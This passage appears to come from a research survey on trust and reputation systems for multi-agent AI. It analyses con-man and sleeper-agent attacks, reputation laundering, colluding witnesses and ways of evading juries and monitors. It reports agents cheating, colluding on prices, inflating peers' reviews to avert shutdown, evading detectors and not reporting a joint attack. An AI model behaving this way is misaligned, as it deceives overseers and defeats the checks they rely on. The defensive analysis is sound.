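Without forgetting, the supplier can accumulate trust indefinitely, and 1,000 good orders would offset 1,000 betrayals. Forgetting prevents this, but it also makes the score recover quickly. After the seventh betrayal, a single good order raises the score from 0.48 to 0.52. The supplier can then alternate good and bad orders indefinitely. If a client orders whenever the score is above 0.5, the supplier can cheat that client every time and raise its score again by filling other buyers' small orders honestly.

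Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, proved a general result about this kind of cycle. To keep a Beta score without forgetting at a level T, a con-man needs only

T / (1 − T) good acts for each betrayal

The con-man can keep its score steady by doing 4 good acts for each bad one at a score of 0.8, 9 at 0.9 and 19 at 0.95. For example, adding nine good outcomes and one bad one to a record that is 90 per cent good leaves it 90 per cent good. The con-man can therefore continue indefinitely without knowing anything about the buyer's settings.

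In Kerr and Cohen's marketplace, a seller makes a profit of 25 on an honest sale of 100 and 100 on a fraudulent one. Nine honest sales and one fraud therefore earn 9 × 25 + 100 = 325, compared with 250 for ten honest sales. If the seller saves the fraud for a sale of 1,000, it earns 1,225 in total, compared with 475 if that last sale is honest.

Salehi-Abari and White propose a rule, AER, under which each betrayal takes longer to repair than the last. While trust T is positive, a good act raises it by α(1 − T), and a betrayal lowers it by an amount that depends on a second number, b. After every betrayal, the rule makes α smaller and b larger:

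α ← α(1 − b) and b ← b + γ(1 − b)

If α starts at 0.1, b at 0.2, and γ is 0.1, a con-man needs 4 good acts to regain its earlier trust after its first betrayal, then 8, 15, 30 and 66 after the next four. The proof that no fixed cycle can exploit the rule forever is sound, but it covers only con-men. An honest supplier that botches 5 per cent of its orders delivers about 19 good ones between mistakes, so from the fourth mistake on, it will usually make another before it has recovered. Because the rule never resets α or b, AER would eventually distrust every honest agent that makes occasional mistakes.

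### DynaTrust

Several newer systems also make trust easier to lose than to gain. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed to counter *sleeper agents*, which behave well until a particular trigger appears and then attack.

DynaTrust screens every instruction that one agent sends another. A small, fast language model lets through those that are clearly harmless, and a jury of agents decides about the rest. The system picks jurors whose role fits the subject and whose trust score is high enough. Each juror rates the risk from 0 to 1 and states how confident it is. A rating above 0.85 counts as a vote that the instruction is harmful, and the weight of each vote is the juror's trust score multiplied by its stated confidence.

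The verdict then changes the sender's trust score, which is g/(g + h), where g is the total of good evidence and h the total of bad:

after a safe instruction: g ← g + w

after an unsafe one: h ← h + wΨ

The weight w is at least 1 and higher for critical tasks. The penalty Ψ is much greater than 1, so one unsafe instruction outweighs many safe ones. If an agent's score falls below 0.3, the system cuts it off and replaces it with a new copy with the same role but none of its memory.

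Li and colleagues tested this on teams of agents that write code, using four software frameworks and five language models. Ordinary programming tasks outnumbered attack triggers by five to one. The table shows average percentages. The share of attacks blocked excludes attacks that the models refused without help.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
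|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 85.4 | – |
| Isolate an agent after one failure | 94.8 | 66.5 | 15.3 |
| DynaTrust | 92.4 | 84.9 | 2.2 |

An earlier defence, AgentShield, blocked 48.7 per cent of attacks. DynaTrust was almost as secure as a zero-tolerance policy, and the team lost hardly any useful work by using it.

Most of this protection, however, came from reading the messages. With trust updating switched off but the screening and jury still in place, the system blocked about 80 per cent of attacks on average. Updating trust added about 12 percentage points and cut false alarms from about 7 to 2 per cent. These gains are worthwhile, but they depend on a jury that can recognize an attack. The attacks tested were based on AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. If a supplier agent merely misstates its stock, a jury may see nothing wrong, and the lie will then count as good conduct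 and raise the agent's score.

The sleepers were static adversaries by the definitions used here, because they attacked when the trigger appeared, whatever their score was. An adaptive adversary could also exploit its place on the jury. Jurors state their own confidence, so a liar that always reports full confidence has two thirds more weight than an equally trusted honest juror that reports 0.6. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes most jurors are honest.

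The trust score reacted slowly in the case study, which ran for 100 turns and included 20 attacks. The attacking agent's score dropped sharply after each early attack but partly recovered in between, and it did not fall below 0.3 until turn 69, when it reached 0.226. The replacement had a score of about 0.95 within three turns.

### What a heavier penalty can and can't do

If a share p of an agent's messages pass as safe and all tasks have the same weight, its DynaTrust score settles near

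p / (p + Ψ(1 − p))

Li and colleagues don't give a value for Ψ, so the table shows the results for penalties of 1 (no extra penalty), 10 and 50, assuming that the jury flags every error and every betrayal.

| Agent | Ψ = 1 | Ψ = 10 | Ψ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 5 per cent errors | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Honest, 20 per cent errors | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Liar that betrays one time in 20 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

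With a penalty of 10, the system expels the clumsy honest agent, whose score is just below 0.3, and keeps the liar. With a penalty of 50, it expels the liar but also the honest agent whose error rate is 5 per cent. No penalty can separate these two, because they have the same totals of good and bad outcomes.

A penalty of 10 makes a high score harder to abuse. To keep a score of 0.9, a liar needs 90 good acts for each betrayal instead of nine. But if it only needs to stay above the cut-off of 0.3, five good acts per betrayal are enough, so it can betray on every sixth task.

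Honest agents are most at risk early on. Suppose an agent's record starts with one good outcome and no bad ones, which gives it DynaTrust's starting score of 1. With a penalty of 10, any flagged error in its first four turns pushes it below 0.3. If honest agents have a 5 per cent error rate, the system would expel about 19 per cent of them in those four turns. A designer could avoid this by starting every agent with a longer imaginary record, but a sleeper would get the same credit.

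How much this matters depends on how often the jury flags honest work. At the experiments' rate of 2.2 per cent, an honest agent's trust score would settle at a comfortable 0.82. The danger is greater in work where honest mistakes are common and look like sabotage.

### Warm-up tests and random checks

The penalty applies only after someone has noticed a betrayal. Abedini and colleagues tested a system that looks for betrayals by grading agents on questions with known answers. They ran it on the same discussion groups they had used to measure how far one stubborn agent can sway the others.

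A central owner grades the answer each agent gives before the discussion and attaches a trust weight to its messages. The agents can't see their own weights. Their prompt tells them to treat the weights as the main factor in their decision: they should rank their peers by trust, add up the weights behind each option and follow the most trusted agents rather than a simple majority. The owner sets the weights in one of three ways:

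- *Warm-up*: the agents first answer ten test questions. An agent's weight is the square of its share of correct answers, so eight out of ten gives 0.64. The weights then stay frozen.
- *Sparse*: every agent starts at 0.5. The owner grades a random fifth of the real questions and adjusts the weights each time. Nobody can predict which questions will count.
- *Combined*: the owner sets the weights with a warm-up and then adjusts them with random checks.

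The static attacker defends wrong answers from the beginning. The adaptive attacker knows when the warm-up is, answers those ten questions correctly, and then starts to attack. The table shows the attack success rate, which is again the share of honest agents' answers that the attacker turned from right to wrong, averaged over the three positions in the group and both question sets.

| Model | No trust weights | Static attacker, sparse | Static attacker, warm-up | Adaptive attacker, warm-up | Adaptive attacker, combined |
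|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The warm-up helped all five models against the static attacker. Sparse checks helped four models and made MiniMax worse, although Abedini and colleagues write that the success rate fell for every model.

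Frozen warm-up weights did far worse against the adaptive attacker than using no trust system. The attack success rate rose to between 0.46 and 0.95. GPT-OSS-120B, which had been the hardest model to mislead, became the easiest.

The weights alone don't explain this. Suppose the attacker has a weight of 1 and each honest agent has 0.64. In a fully connected group of six, an honest agent hears from four honest peers with a combined weight of 2.56, so a correct tally would still favour them. Yet if the average of 0.95 counts the three positions equally, the attacker succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time in fully connected groups too. The agents seem to have deferred to the most trusted speaker instead of adding up the weights. GPT-OSS-120B may have followed the instruction to put trust first most closely.

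A frozen warm-up is therefore worth having only if few enough attackers adapt. For GPT-OSS-120B, it does more harm than good when more than about 8 per cent of attackers adapt. The threshold is 12 per cent for MiniMax, 21 for GPT-5 mini, 33 for Qwen and 49 for Ministral.

Adding random checks after the warm-up lowered the attack's success rate to between 0.08 and 0.36. Abedini and colleagues recommend combining the two as a practical compromise. But only Ministral and Qwen were then harder to mislead than they had been without trust weights. GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax were still easier to mislead.

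On these figures, it might be better to drop the warm-up. An attacker that behaves well only during the warm-up gains nothing if there isn't one, so it should do about as well against sparse checks as the static attacker did. The static attacker's rate against sparse checks is lower than the combined system's rate for all five models, and much lower for GPT-5 mini (0.02 compared with 0.35). However, dropping the warm-up would weaken protection against static attackers for three of the models, because every agent would start with the same weight and the checks take time to tell them apart.

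The adaptive attacker in this experiment was crude. It earned trust during the warm-up and then attacked openly, so random checks soon caught it. An attacker that gave a wrong answer to one question in 20 would fail only about one check in each set of 100 questions. One that gave a wrong answer only on a single important question would have an 80 per cent chance of not being checked on it. The owner grades only the answer given before the discussion, so an attacker could also keep a perfect score while starting with the right answer, pretending to change its mind and then arguing for the wrong one. Abedini and colleagues tested none of these attackers, and they ran the trust experiments with only one set of personalities, a very stubborn and persuasive attacker among moderately stubborn honest agents.

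Random checks also need ground truth for real tasks. The owner of a question set already has the answers, but a purchasing agent with 200 deliveries would have to inspect 40 of them to check a fifth, and keep suppliers from knowing in advance which ones. For advice whose quality shows only after months, or never, there may be nothing to check. Agents that belong to different companies may also have no common owner to grade them.

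## Can a good record on one task be used to win trust on another?

A record that passes every check can still mislead if it comes from a different kind of work. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, imagine agents bidding to look for security flaws in a financial program that controls $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with 92 per cent success. Another has completed 50 debugging jobs with 88 per cent success and 30 security audits with 85 per cent. A single score favours the first agent by 0.92 to 0.87, although fixing bugs is weak evidence of skill at finding security flaws.

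*Skill-conditional trust* means keeping a separate score for each agent on each skill. Chishti and colleagues propose a "reputation card" for each kind of work, so that someone choosing a security auditor considers only the security card. Splitting an agent's record this way leaves less evidence on each card. The second agent's security card covers only 30 of its 80 jobs, and an agent new to auditing has an empty one.

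Many systems use evidence from related skills to judge how far to trust an agent on a given task. *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic* (2013) proposes transferring trust between contexts in proportion to their similarity. In *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets*, Kokkodis and Ipeirotis (2016) estimated the quality of human freelancers in each category of work from their own ratings and those of freelancers with similar histories. On over a million jobs, their predictions were up to 25 per cent more accurate than simpler ones based on feedback.

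### How borrowing works

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study both the benefits and the dangers of borrowing. They score an agent on a skill by taking a weighted mean of its results on all skills:

score on skill k = Σ wⱼnⱼoⱼ / Σ wⱼnⱼ

Here nⱼ is the number of tasks the agent has done in skill j, and oⱼ is its average result on them, from 0 to 1. The weight wⱼ is 1 for skill k itself, β for related skills and 0 for unrelated ones.

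Suppose an agent has done 20 note-taking tasks with an average result of 0.9, and two payment tasks, one of which failed. If β is 0, its payment score is 0.5. If β is 0.1, the score is (2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.9) / (2 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.70. If β is 1, the score is 0.86, which is the agent's average over all 22 tasks.

Xia and Wang judge a scoring method by its *routing regret*, which is the true ability of the best available agent minus that of the agent with the highest score, averaged over the skills. They simulated 12 agents with four skills in two related groups. When the agents differed greatly and had done only about one task per skill, separate scores gave a regret of 0.176, and borrowing reduced it to 0.107. A β of 0.1 was enough for nearly all of the benefit.

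Borrowing evidence from one task to judge an agent on another helped only when agents were specialised, evidence was sparse and skills were correlated. A single overall score works well when agents are much alike, and separate scores for each skill work well when evidence is plentiful. When skills assumed to be related were not, borrowing increased regret by 0.018. An adaptive version avoids this by multiplying β by the measured correlation between the two skills and borrowing nothing if the correlation is negative.

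Language models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. This pattern mostly reflects general ability. In *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the average correlation between 45 models' scores on different tasks was 0.66. After the researchers removed the effect of general ability, it fell to 0.09, though it was still 0.38 for tasks from the same family. A good record on a very different task therefore mainly shows how good an agent is overall, which an overall score would also show.

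### How much do real agents specialise?

Xia and Wang used published results from AppWorld to see whether real agents differ enough for separate scores to be useful. In this benchmark, agents carry out a user's requests in simulated apps for payments, music, messages and so on. A program then checks whether the agent made the requested changes and no others (*HyperAgent*, 2026).

The 14 agents combined several planning methods with four language models, and all had attempted the same 168 tasks. Xia and Wang treated each task's main app as the skill, which gave seven skills with about 24 tasks each. The best single agent succeeded on 48.8 per cent of tasks. Choosing the best agent for each app raised this to 54.2 per cent, and choosing the best agent for each task with hindsight would have raised it to 79.8 per cent.

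They repeated the comparison on other sets of tasks, using a graded score from 0 to 1 instead of plain success:

| Tasks | Tasks per agent and skill | Average correlation between skills | Gain from choosing by skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set | 24 | 0.79 | 0.041 |
| Standard set, difficulty 1 | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 |
| Standard set, difficulty 2 | 12 | 0.62 | 0.089 |
| Standard set, difficulty 3 | 9 | 0.68 | 0.059 |
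| Challenge set | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 |

Xia and Wang conclude that the gain is larger when skills are less correlated, but chance could produce much the same pattern. They picked the best agent for each skill and measured its advantage on the same tasks, so an agent that was just lucky on one app would look like a specialist. Luck matters more when there are fewer tasks, and the gains are largest in the smallest samples. Random noise also lowers the measured correlations.

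The effect can be large. Suppose three identical agents each succeed at random on half of their tasks. With 24 tasks in each of seven skills, picking the apparent winner for each skill would seem to beat picking the apparent overall winner by about five percentage points, the same gain that Xia and Wang measured. Real agents tend to fail on the same tasks, which makes the effect smaller, but the 168 tasks are only 56 scenarios in three variants each, which makes it larger.

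Newer models show a similar gain. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 14 current models 294 questions of seven types. The best single model answered 245 correctly, and using the best model for each type would have given 266 correct answers. Lee points out that these figures also come from choosing and scoring models on the same questions. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) tested programs that choose a model for each question, using questions the programs had not been trained on. On four benchmarks, the best of these programs beat the best single model by only 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points.

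### Laundering a reputation

Borrowing allows an agent to turn a good record on a cheap skill into trust on a valuable one, which Xia and Wang call reputation laundering. They added an attacker to the AppWorld data that has perfect results in the note-taking app, has never done a phone task and has no ability to do one. After a single note-taking task, its score for phone tasks is

(β × 1 × 1) / (β × 1) = 1

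The weight β cancels out of the attacker's score, so lowering it doesn't help unless it reaches 0. The number of note-taking tasks also cancels, so one task works as well as 24. This happens because β only sets how much borrowed evidence counts relative to direct evidence, and the attacker has no direct evidence. The honest agents have all failed at some phone tasks, so their scores are below the attacker's score of 1, and the attacker gets all the phone work.

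Routing regret rises from 0 to 0.94. This figure seems to be the loss on phone tasks alone, although the formula for regret averages over all skills, because using the best agent for each app yields an average of only 0.784 over the whole set. If the attacker took over only the phone tasks, average regret over the seven skills would be about 0.13.

This attacker doesn't have to lie, because it really did take the notes and a program confirmed it. A certificate that proves who did the work (attestation) would therefore only confirm a true record. The system's mistake is to infer from an agent's note-taking how well it will do phone tasks. Results on the two skills have a correlation of 0.86 among the 14 honest agents, but this need not hold for other agents, since anyone can build one that is good only at notes. The attacker also doesn't have to change its behaviour, unlike a supplier that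 fills small orders honestly in order to cheat on a large one. An honest newcomer that had completed one note-taking task would also score 1 for phone tasks and do just as much damage.

A single overall score has the same flaw, because an agent with one success and no failures has a perfect average. The attack can also make the overall score look like the better choice. On the honest agents' records for these two skills, choosing by skill gains 0.19 over using one agent for everything. If the single-agent baseline includes the attacker's record, that gain becomes an apparent loss of 0.06. An operator that relied on this comparison would stop using separate scores and might give the attacker all the work.

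### Which defences work

Xia and Wang tested several defences with β at 0.1 and examined limits on β and on the amount of evidence algebraically.

| Defence | Regret under attack | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how many note-taking tasks count | 0.94 | One task is enough |
| Lower β, but not to 0 | 0.94 | β cancels |
| Borrow in proportion to measured correlation | 0.94 | The two skills really are correlated among honest agents |
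| Cap the borrowed evidence | 0.94 | The attacker still has no direct evidence to offset it |
| Flag agents with perfect results on one skill and none on the other | 0.94 | The flag found every attacker without false alarms, but flagging alone doesn't change the routing |
| No borrowing without direct evidence | 0 | The attacker gets no score for phone tasks |

The last defence is the *zero-evidence rule*: an agent that has never attempted a task in a skill can't borrow evidence for it from other skills. An attacker can get around the rule by attempting one phone task and failing. With B perfect note-taking tasks, its phone score is then 0.1B / (0.1B + 1), so the number of tasks matters again. In Xia and Wang's test, the attacker needed 64 note-taking tasks, for a score of 0.86, to win the phone work back. An attacker needs more than 40 to beat an honest agent with a score of 0.8, and more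 than 90 to beat one with 0.9. Halving β would double these numbers.

Attackers that had failed two or more phone tasks did not succeed with up to 64 note-taking tasks. By the formula, however, two failures only double the number of note-taking tasks required, and an attacker has no reason to fail more than once, so this isn't a firm barrier.

An attacker could get around the rule more easily by completing one easy phone task, which would give it a score of 1 without any borrowing. Xia and Wang rule this out by assuming that their attacker fails every phone task it attempts. To prevent it in practice, the rule needs a higher minimum than one task, or a scoring formula that doesn't give a perfect score for a single success.

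The Beta score is such a formula, because it starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With a β of 0.1, one successful note-taking task would give the attacker a phone score of 1.1/2.1, or 0.52. To beat an honest agent with a score of 0.9, it would need more than 80 such tasks, or more than 160 if β were 0.05. If β were 0.1 and at most 50 note-taking tasks counted, they could not raise its score above 0.86. Limits on β and on the amount of evidence are therefore useless only when scores have no such starting point. When scores do have one, the limits force the attacker to do more tasks, though 80 easy tasks may still be little work for access to valuable jobs.

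An operator can also stop borrowing altogether by setting β to 0, which keeps a separate score for each skill. This preserves the gain of 0.19 that Xia and Wang argue the system would lose if it tried to escape the attack by refusing to condition trust on skill. They also report that 24 tasks per skill are enough for separate scores to work fairly well, so borrowing has little to offer on AppWorld. The hard case is a market where most agents have done only a few tasks in each skill.

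In such a market, the zero-evidence rule withholds borrowed evidence from the agents that need it most. Xia and Wang's test could not show this problem, because all 14 honest agents had attempted every task. The flag's perfect accuracy also depended on this, because an honest newcomer with a perfect record in one app would look exactly like an attacker. Under the rule, somebody has to give newcomers trial work, as EigenTrust does by sometimes choosing peers with a score of 0. Testing 14 agents once in each of seven skills takes 98 tasks, and testing them five times takes 490. Chishti and colleagues suggest demonstration tasks or jobs in a closed test environment, where failures do little harm, but they don't say how much of this a newcomer should have to do.

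### Where the result applies

Xia and Wang simulated the attack by adding an invented record to a table of results and recalculating the scores, without running any agents. The cancellation of β is algebraic, so it holds for any agents scored with this formula. But the figures of 0.94 and 64 tasks come from one pair of skills and a small pool of agents built on older models such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Newer agents can do much better on AppWorld. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* lists an average of 0.73 for an agent built on Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.18 for one built on GPT-4 Turbo. A real orchestrator that read the record as well as the score might also notice that an agent had never done a phone task.

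In AppWorld, a program checks every outcome, so all the evidence in the table is true except the attacker's invented record, which could also have been true. Xia and Wang exclude work such as translation and summarising, where no program can check whether the result is good. For that work, a system has to rely on ratings from customers or other agents, and an attacker that can arrange false ratings for phone tasks can satisfy the zero-evidence rule without ever doing a phone task.

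## What if hostile agents vouch for one another?

A supplier that has never delivered a turbine can have a good record for turbines if other buyers make up reports of deliveries. *False praise* makes an agent look more reliable than it is, and *false blame* makes it look less reliable. In *coordinated testimony*, several agents agree on what to report, so their lies seem to confirm one another.

Language models sometimes misjudge or misreport their peers even when nobody has bribed them. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that models inflated the performance reviews of other models when a poor review might have led to a shutdown. AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes how a group of agents looking for saboteurs wrongly blamed GPT-5, a member of the group. GPT-5 had technical problems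 and was unusually quiet, which made the others suspicious. DeepSeek-V3.2 then claimed to have found a hidden pattern in the blank spaces of a script GPT-5 had written. Every other agent voted with DeepSeek, so one agent's mistake looked like the judgement of several.

Agents can also agree to vouch for one another. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) notes that reviewers and applicants collude in human peer review, and that simulations with language-model agents reproduce this collusion.

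### When discounting poor witnesses fails

A simple defence is to discard reports that are far from the median. Suppose a supplier delivers properly half the time. Six honest buyers each report five good orders and five bad ones, and four accomplices each report ten good orders and no bad ones. The median report has a Beta score of 0.5, so the filter drops the accomplices' reports, which score 0.92. The remaining reports give a combined score of 0.5, which matches the supplier's actual delivery rate.

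With four honest buyers and six accomplices, the median is 0.92 and the filter drops the honest reports instead. The supplier then scores 0.98, compared with 0.79 without a filter, so the defence inflates the score further once liars are in the majority.

The same thing can happen more gradually if witnesses earn reputation by agreeing with one another. Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, describe a network in which language models rank one another's answers, and models with better reputations have more influence. The network answered 85.9 per cent of a set of hard science questions correctly, compared with 68.7 per cent for majority voting among the same models. But a model's reputation depends partly on how well its rankings match the consensus. Suppose it depended only on that, and moved a tenth of the way towards 1 each round the model agreed with the consensus and a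 tenth of the way towards 0 each round it didn't. If six liars who vote together and four honest models all start at 0.5, then after ten rounds the liars are at 0.83 and the honest models at 0.17, and the liars' share of the voting weight has risen from 60 to 88 per cent. Fortytwo also tests new members' competence, but this doesn't exclude competent liars.

TRAVOS rates each witness by its past accuracy, but an accomplice can build a good record by reporting accurately on things that don't matter to it. Suppose it has recommended screw suppliers in 50 reports that fell in the top band, and 48 of the buyer's own orders with them went well. TRAVOS then calculates a probability of 0.999 that its next report in that band is accurate. If the accomplice now invents 17 good turbine orders and one bad one, the report counts almost in full, as 16.9 good orders and 1.0 bad. When the turbine fails,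 the probability falls only to 0.996, so another false report in that band would also count almost in full.

The buyer could score each witness separately for each kind of order, or give more weight to high-stakes reports, but either change would leave it with less evidence about each witness.

### A clique in EigenTrust

EigenTrust weights each peer's opinions by that peer's own global score, so it should give little weight to strangers who praise one another, unless they receive enough trust from peers outside their group.

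Suppose a clique of hostile peers gives all its trust to its own members. Honest peers give it a share ε of their trust, because some members have served them well. In each round, a share a of all trust returns to pre-trusted peers, all of them honest. Let x be the clique's share of the network's trust. The clique keeps what it has and gains ε of the honest peers' share, and both amounts shrink by the factor 1 − a. When the scores stop changing,

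x = (1 − a) × (x + ε(1 − x))

and solving for x gives

x = (1 − a)ε / (1 − (1 − a)(1 − ε))

If ε = 0.05 and there are no pre-trusted peers, then a = 0 and x = 0.05/0.05 = 1. The clique ends up with all the trust because a little flows in every round and none flows out. If it starts with no trust, it has more than half after 14 rounds and more than 99 per cent after 90.

If a is 0.15, x is 0.0425/0.1925, or about 22 per cent. The table shows the clique's final share for other values.

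| Share of honest peers' trust that goes to the clique | a = 0.05 | a = 0.15 | a = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 16% | 5% | 2% |
| 5 per cent | 49% | 22% | 10% |
| 20 per cent | 79% | 53% | 32% |

Pre-trusted peers therefore prevent a complete takeover, but the clique's final share of trust is still more than four times the 5 per cent that honest peers gave it. The share is this high because the clique's members trust only one another. If they gave half their trust to honest peers, the clique's share would be only 7 per cent.

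The number of members doesn't appear in the formula, so a smaller clique has a higher score per member. In a network of 1,000 peers, the members of a clique of ten would have an average score of 2.2 per cent, about 28 times the average for honest peers.

The clique has to earn its 5 per cent by providing good service, but different members can do the cheating. One member can satisfy honest peers and pass all the trust it receives to another, which uploads fakes. A peer that receives a fake lowers its trust in the uploader only, and EigenTrust does not penalize the member that vouched for the uploader.

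The calculation also assumes that every pre-trusted peer is honest. If one of five pre-trusted peers with equal shares secretly belongs to the clique, the clique's share rises from 22 to 38 per cent. Designers can reduce the clique's share by raising a, but this gives the pre-trusted peers more power over everyone's score. With a at 0.30, they always hold at least 30 per cent of all trust.

### What agreement among copies is worth

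Witnesses who agree can also mislead a buyer without lying. If they run on the same language model, they may all misread an invoice in the same way.

Suppose n buyers rate a supplier. Each rating has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two buyers have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average rating is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent ratings would have a variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when

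m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten reports with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 carry as much information as about 1.8 independent reports (10/5.5). Adding more reports hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent reports can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

Suppose each report is right 80 per cent of the time, and a buyer initially thinks a supplier is equally likely to be good or bad. If ten independent reports all call the supplier good, the odds that it is good are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. If the ten reports provide only as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, the odds are roughly 12 to 1, so a buyer that mistakes copied reports for independent ones will be far too confident.

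The correlation that matters is between errors, because reports on a good supplier should agree anyway. Copies of the same model can make very similar choices. Anthropic describes one experiment in which 18 of 30 agents running on the same model chose the same name for a branch of code. In another, agents could build anything impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. These were choices rather than errors, so they don't give a value for ρ. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models.

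A buyer can do better by consulting fewer but more varied witnesses. Five reports with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 3.6 independent ones, twice as much as ten reports with a correlation of 0.5. Variety also protects against hostile suppliers, since a misleading document that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the others.

### Collusion among language-model agents

Researchers have studied language-model agents that were told to collude and others that colluded without being told to. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of attacks on teams of four agents working in news, education, finance, healthcare or law. In the collusion attack, the attacker changes some agents' instructions so that they work together towards a harmful action, while the others stay honest. In another attack, two agents with similar jobs contradict each other to disrupt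 the task. Such contradictions would be a problem for any defence that detects lies by comparing overlapping reports.

Kavathekar and colleagues tested ten models on a benchmark of 300 attack cases of six types, including 50 cases of collusion. They conclude that teams of AI agents are highly vulnerable. However, their definition of collusion allows for a single hostile agent, so the benchmark doesn't separately measure how much coordination adds to the damage.

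Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, using a simulated social network with 900 ordinary and 100 malicious agents. In one scenario, the malicious agents spread misinformation. In the other, they acted as buyers and sellers in an online marketplace, using tactics such as fake reviews and inflated sales figures. The researchers also varied the number of malicious agents while keeping their total activity the same, so each agent in a larger group acted less often. A single malicious agent reduced the spread of misinformation, whereas groups of more than ten increased it considerably.

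Groups without a leader also did more harm than groups in which a leader assigned the tasks. Ren and colleagues explain this by saying that the leaderless groups behaved in more varied ways. Agents in these groups recognized one another's posts and decided for themselves which to support, so a platform can't stop such a group by removing its leader.

These agents reviewed the results of their actions, shared what they had learned and changed their tactics. When the platform attached warnings to their posts, they wrote more new posts and chose their words more carefully. When it used GPT-4 to find and ban malicious agents, the remaining ones began to behave more like ordinary users. The detector's accuracy fell from 94.7 per cent in the second round of checks to 91.3 per cent in the tenth.

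That decline is more serious than it looks because only a tenth of the agents were malicious at the start, so a detector that never banned anyone would have been about 90 per cent accurate. By the tenth round, the detector had lost most of its advantage over doing nothing. The warnings worked very well in both scenarios, but Ren and colleagues attached them to every malicious post and no others, which a real platform could not do.

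In Anthropic's pricing game, the agents colluded without being told to. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, bought it at the same wholesale price and tried to maximize their own profits. In this type of game, called Bertrand competition, customers choose the cheapest seller, so sellers gain by undercutting one another and the price should fall almost to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny by reading one another's public listings.

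Identical prices don't prove collusion, because competition also makes prices converge. But competitive prices converge near cost, so a purchasing agent that receives the same quote from four suppliers should compare it with an estimate of what the part costs to make, and not count the quotes as four independent opinions about a fair price. Blocking private messages doesn't guarantee independence, because agents can coordinate through their prices, and a monitor that looks for suspicious messages won't detect that.

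### Will honest peers speak up?

Collusion is harder to sustain if other agents notice and report it. Two cases from 2026 give opposite impressions of how likely agents are to do so.

In the first, described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and told them not to cheat. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library, where the system put every solution that passed an automatic check. After the group had solved 37 problems honestly, one agent found a way to cheat. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the other 34. Constantin (2026) notes in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that the researchers had wanted to see how the agents would collaborate, so neither the cheating nor the reaction to it was planned.

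Nine of the agents cheated readily, and five more did so after some hesitation. Another 24 refused and protested, and the remaining 62 never noticed. Among the agents that knew, honest witnesses therefore outnumbered cheats by 24 to 14. The honest agents warned their peers, posted publicly and filed complaints, but nobody was monitoring the complaints channel. The agents also could not dispute a solution or remove it from the library. Some of those that cheated had seen fraudulent solutions enter the library and concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff.

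Honest witnesses can also accuse too widely. One whistleblower posted that the others had solved all 71 problems by cheating, which, taken literally, was false for 37 of them. A system that acted on this post without checking it would have punished agents that had done genuine work.

The second case is a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's agents carried it out during a cybersecurity test and coordinated through a message board they had set up themselves. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson wrote on 26 August that there was no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so.

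Anderson suggests that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, almost every potential witness was a participant. OpenAI had also disabled its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse cyberattacks, so these agents may not be typical.

If only participants can see misconduct and they never report it, a buyer shouldn't treat silence as evidence of honesty, because there would be no complaints whether or not misconduct occurred. An operator can reduce this problem by questioning randomly chosen agents instead of waiting for complaints. In DeepMind's group, a random sample of ten agents would have included at least one whistleblower about 94 per cent of the time. The operator would still have to verify what it heard, because 14 of the agents who weren't whistleblowers had something to hide.

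### Giving peers the power to punish

A later Google DeepMind study gave agents some of the powers the whistleblowers had lacked. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries*, the study again used 100 agents and 71 problems, in more than 200 simulations. When agents had no means of enforcement, 44 to 50 per cent of all proofs were fraudulent. Agents with enforcement powers retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender without punishing any honest agent.

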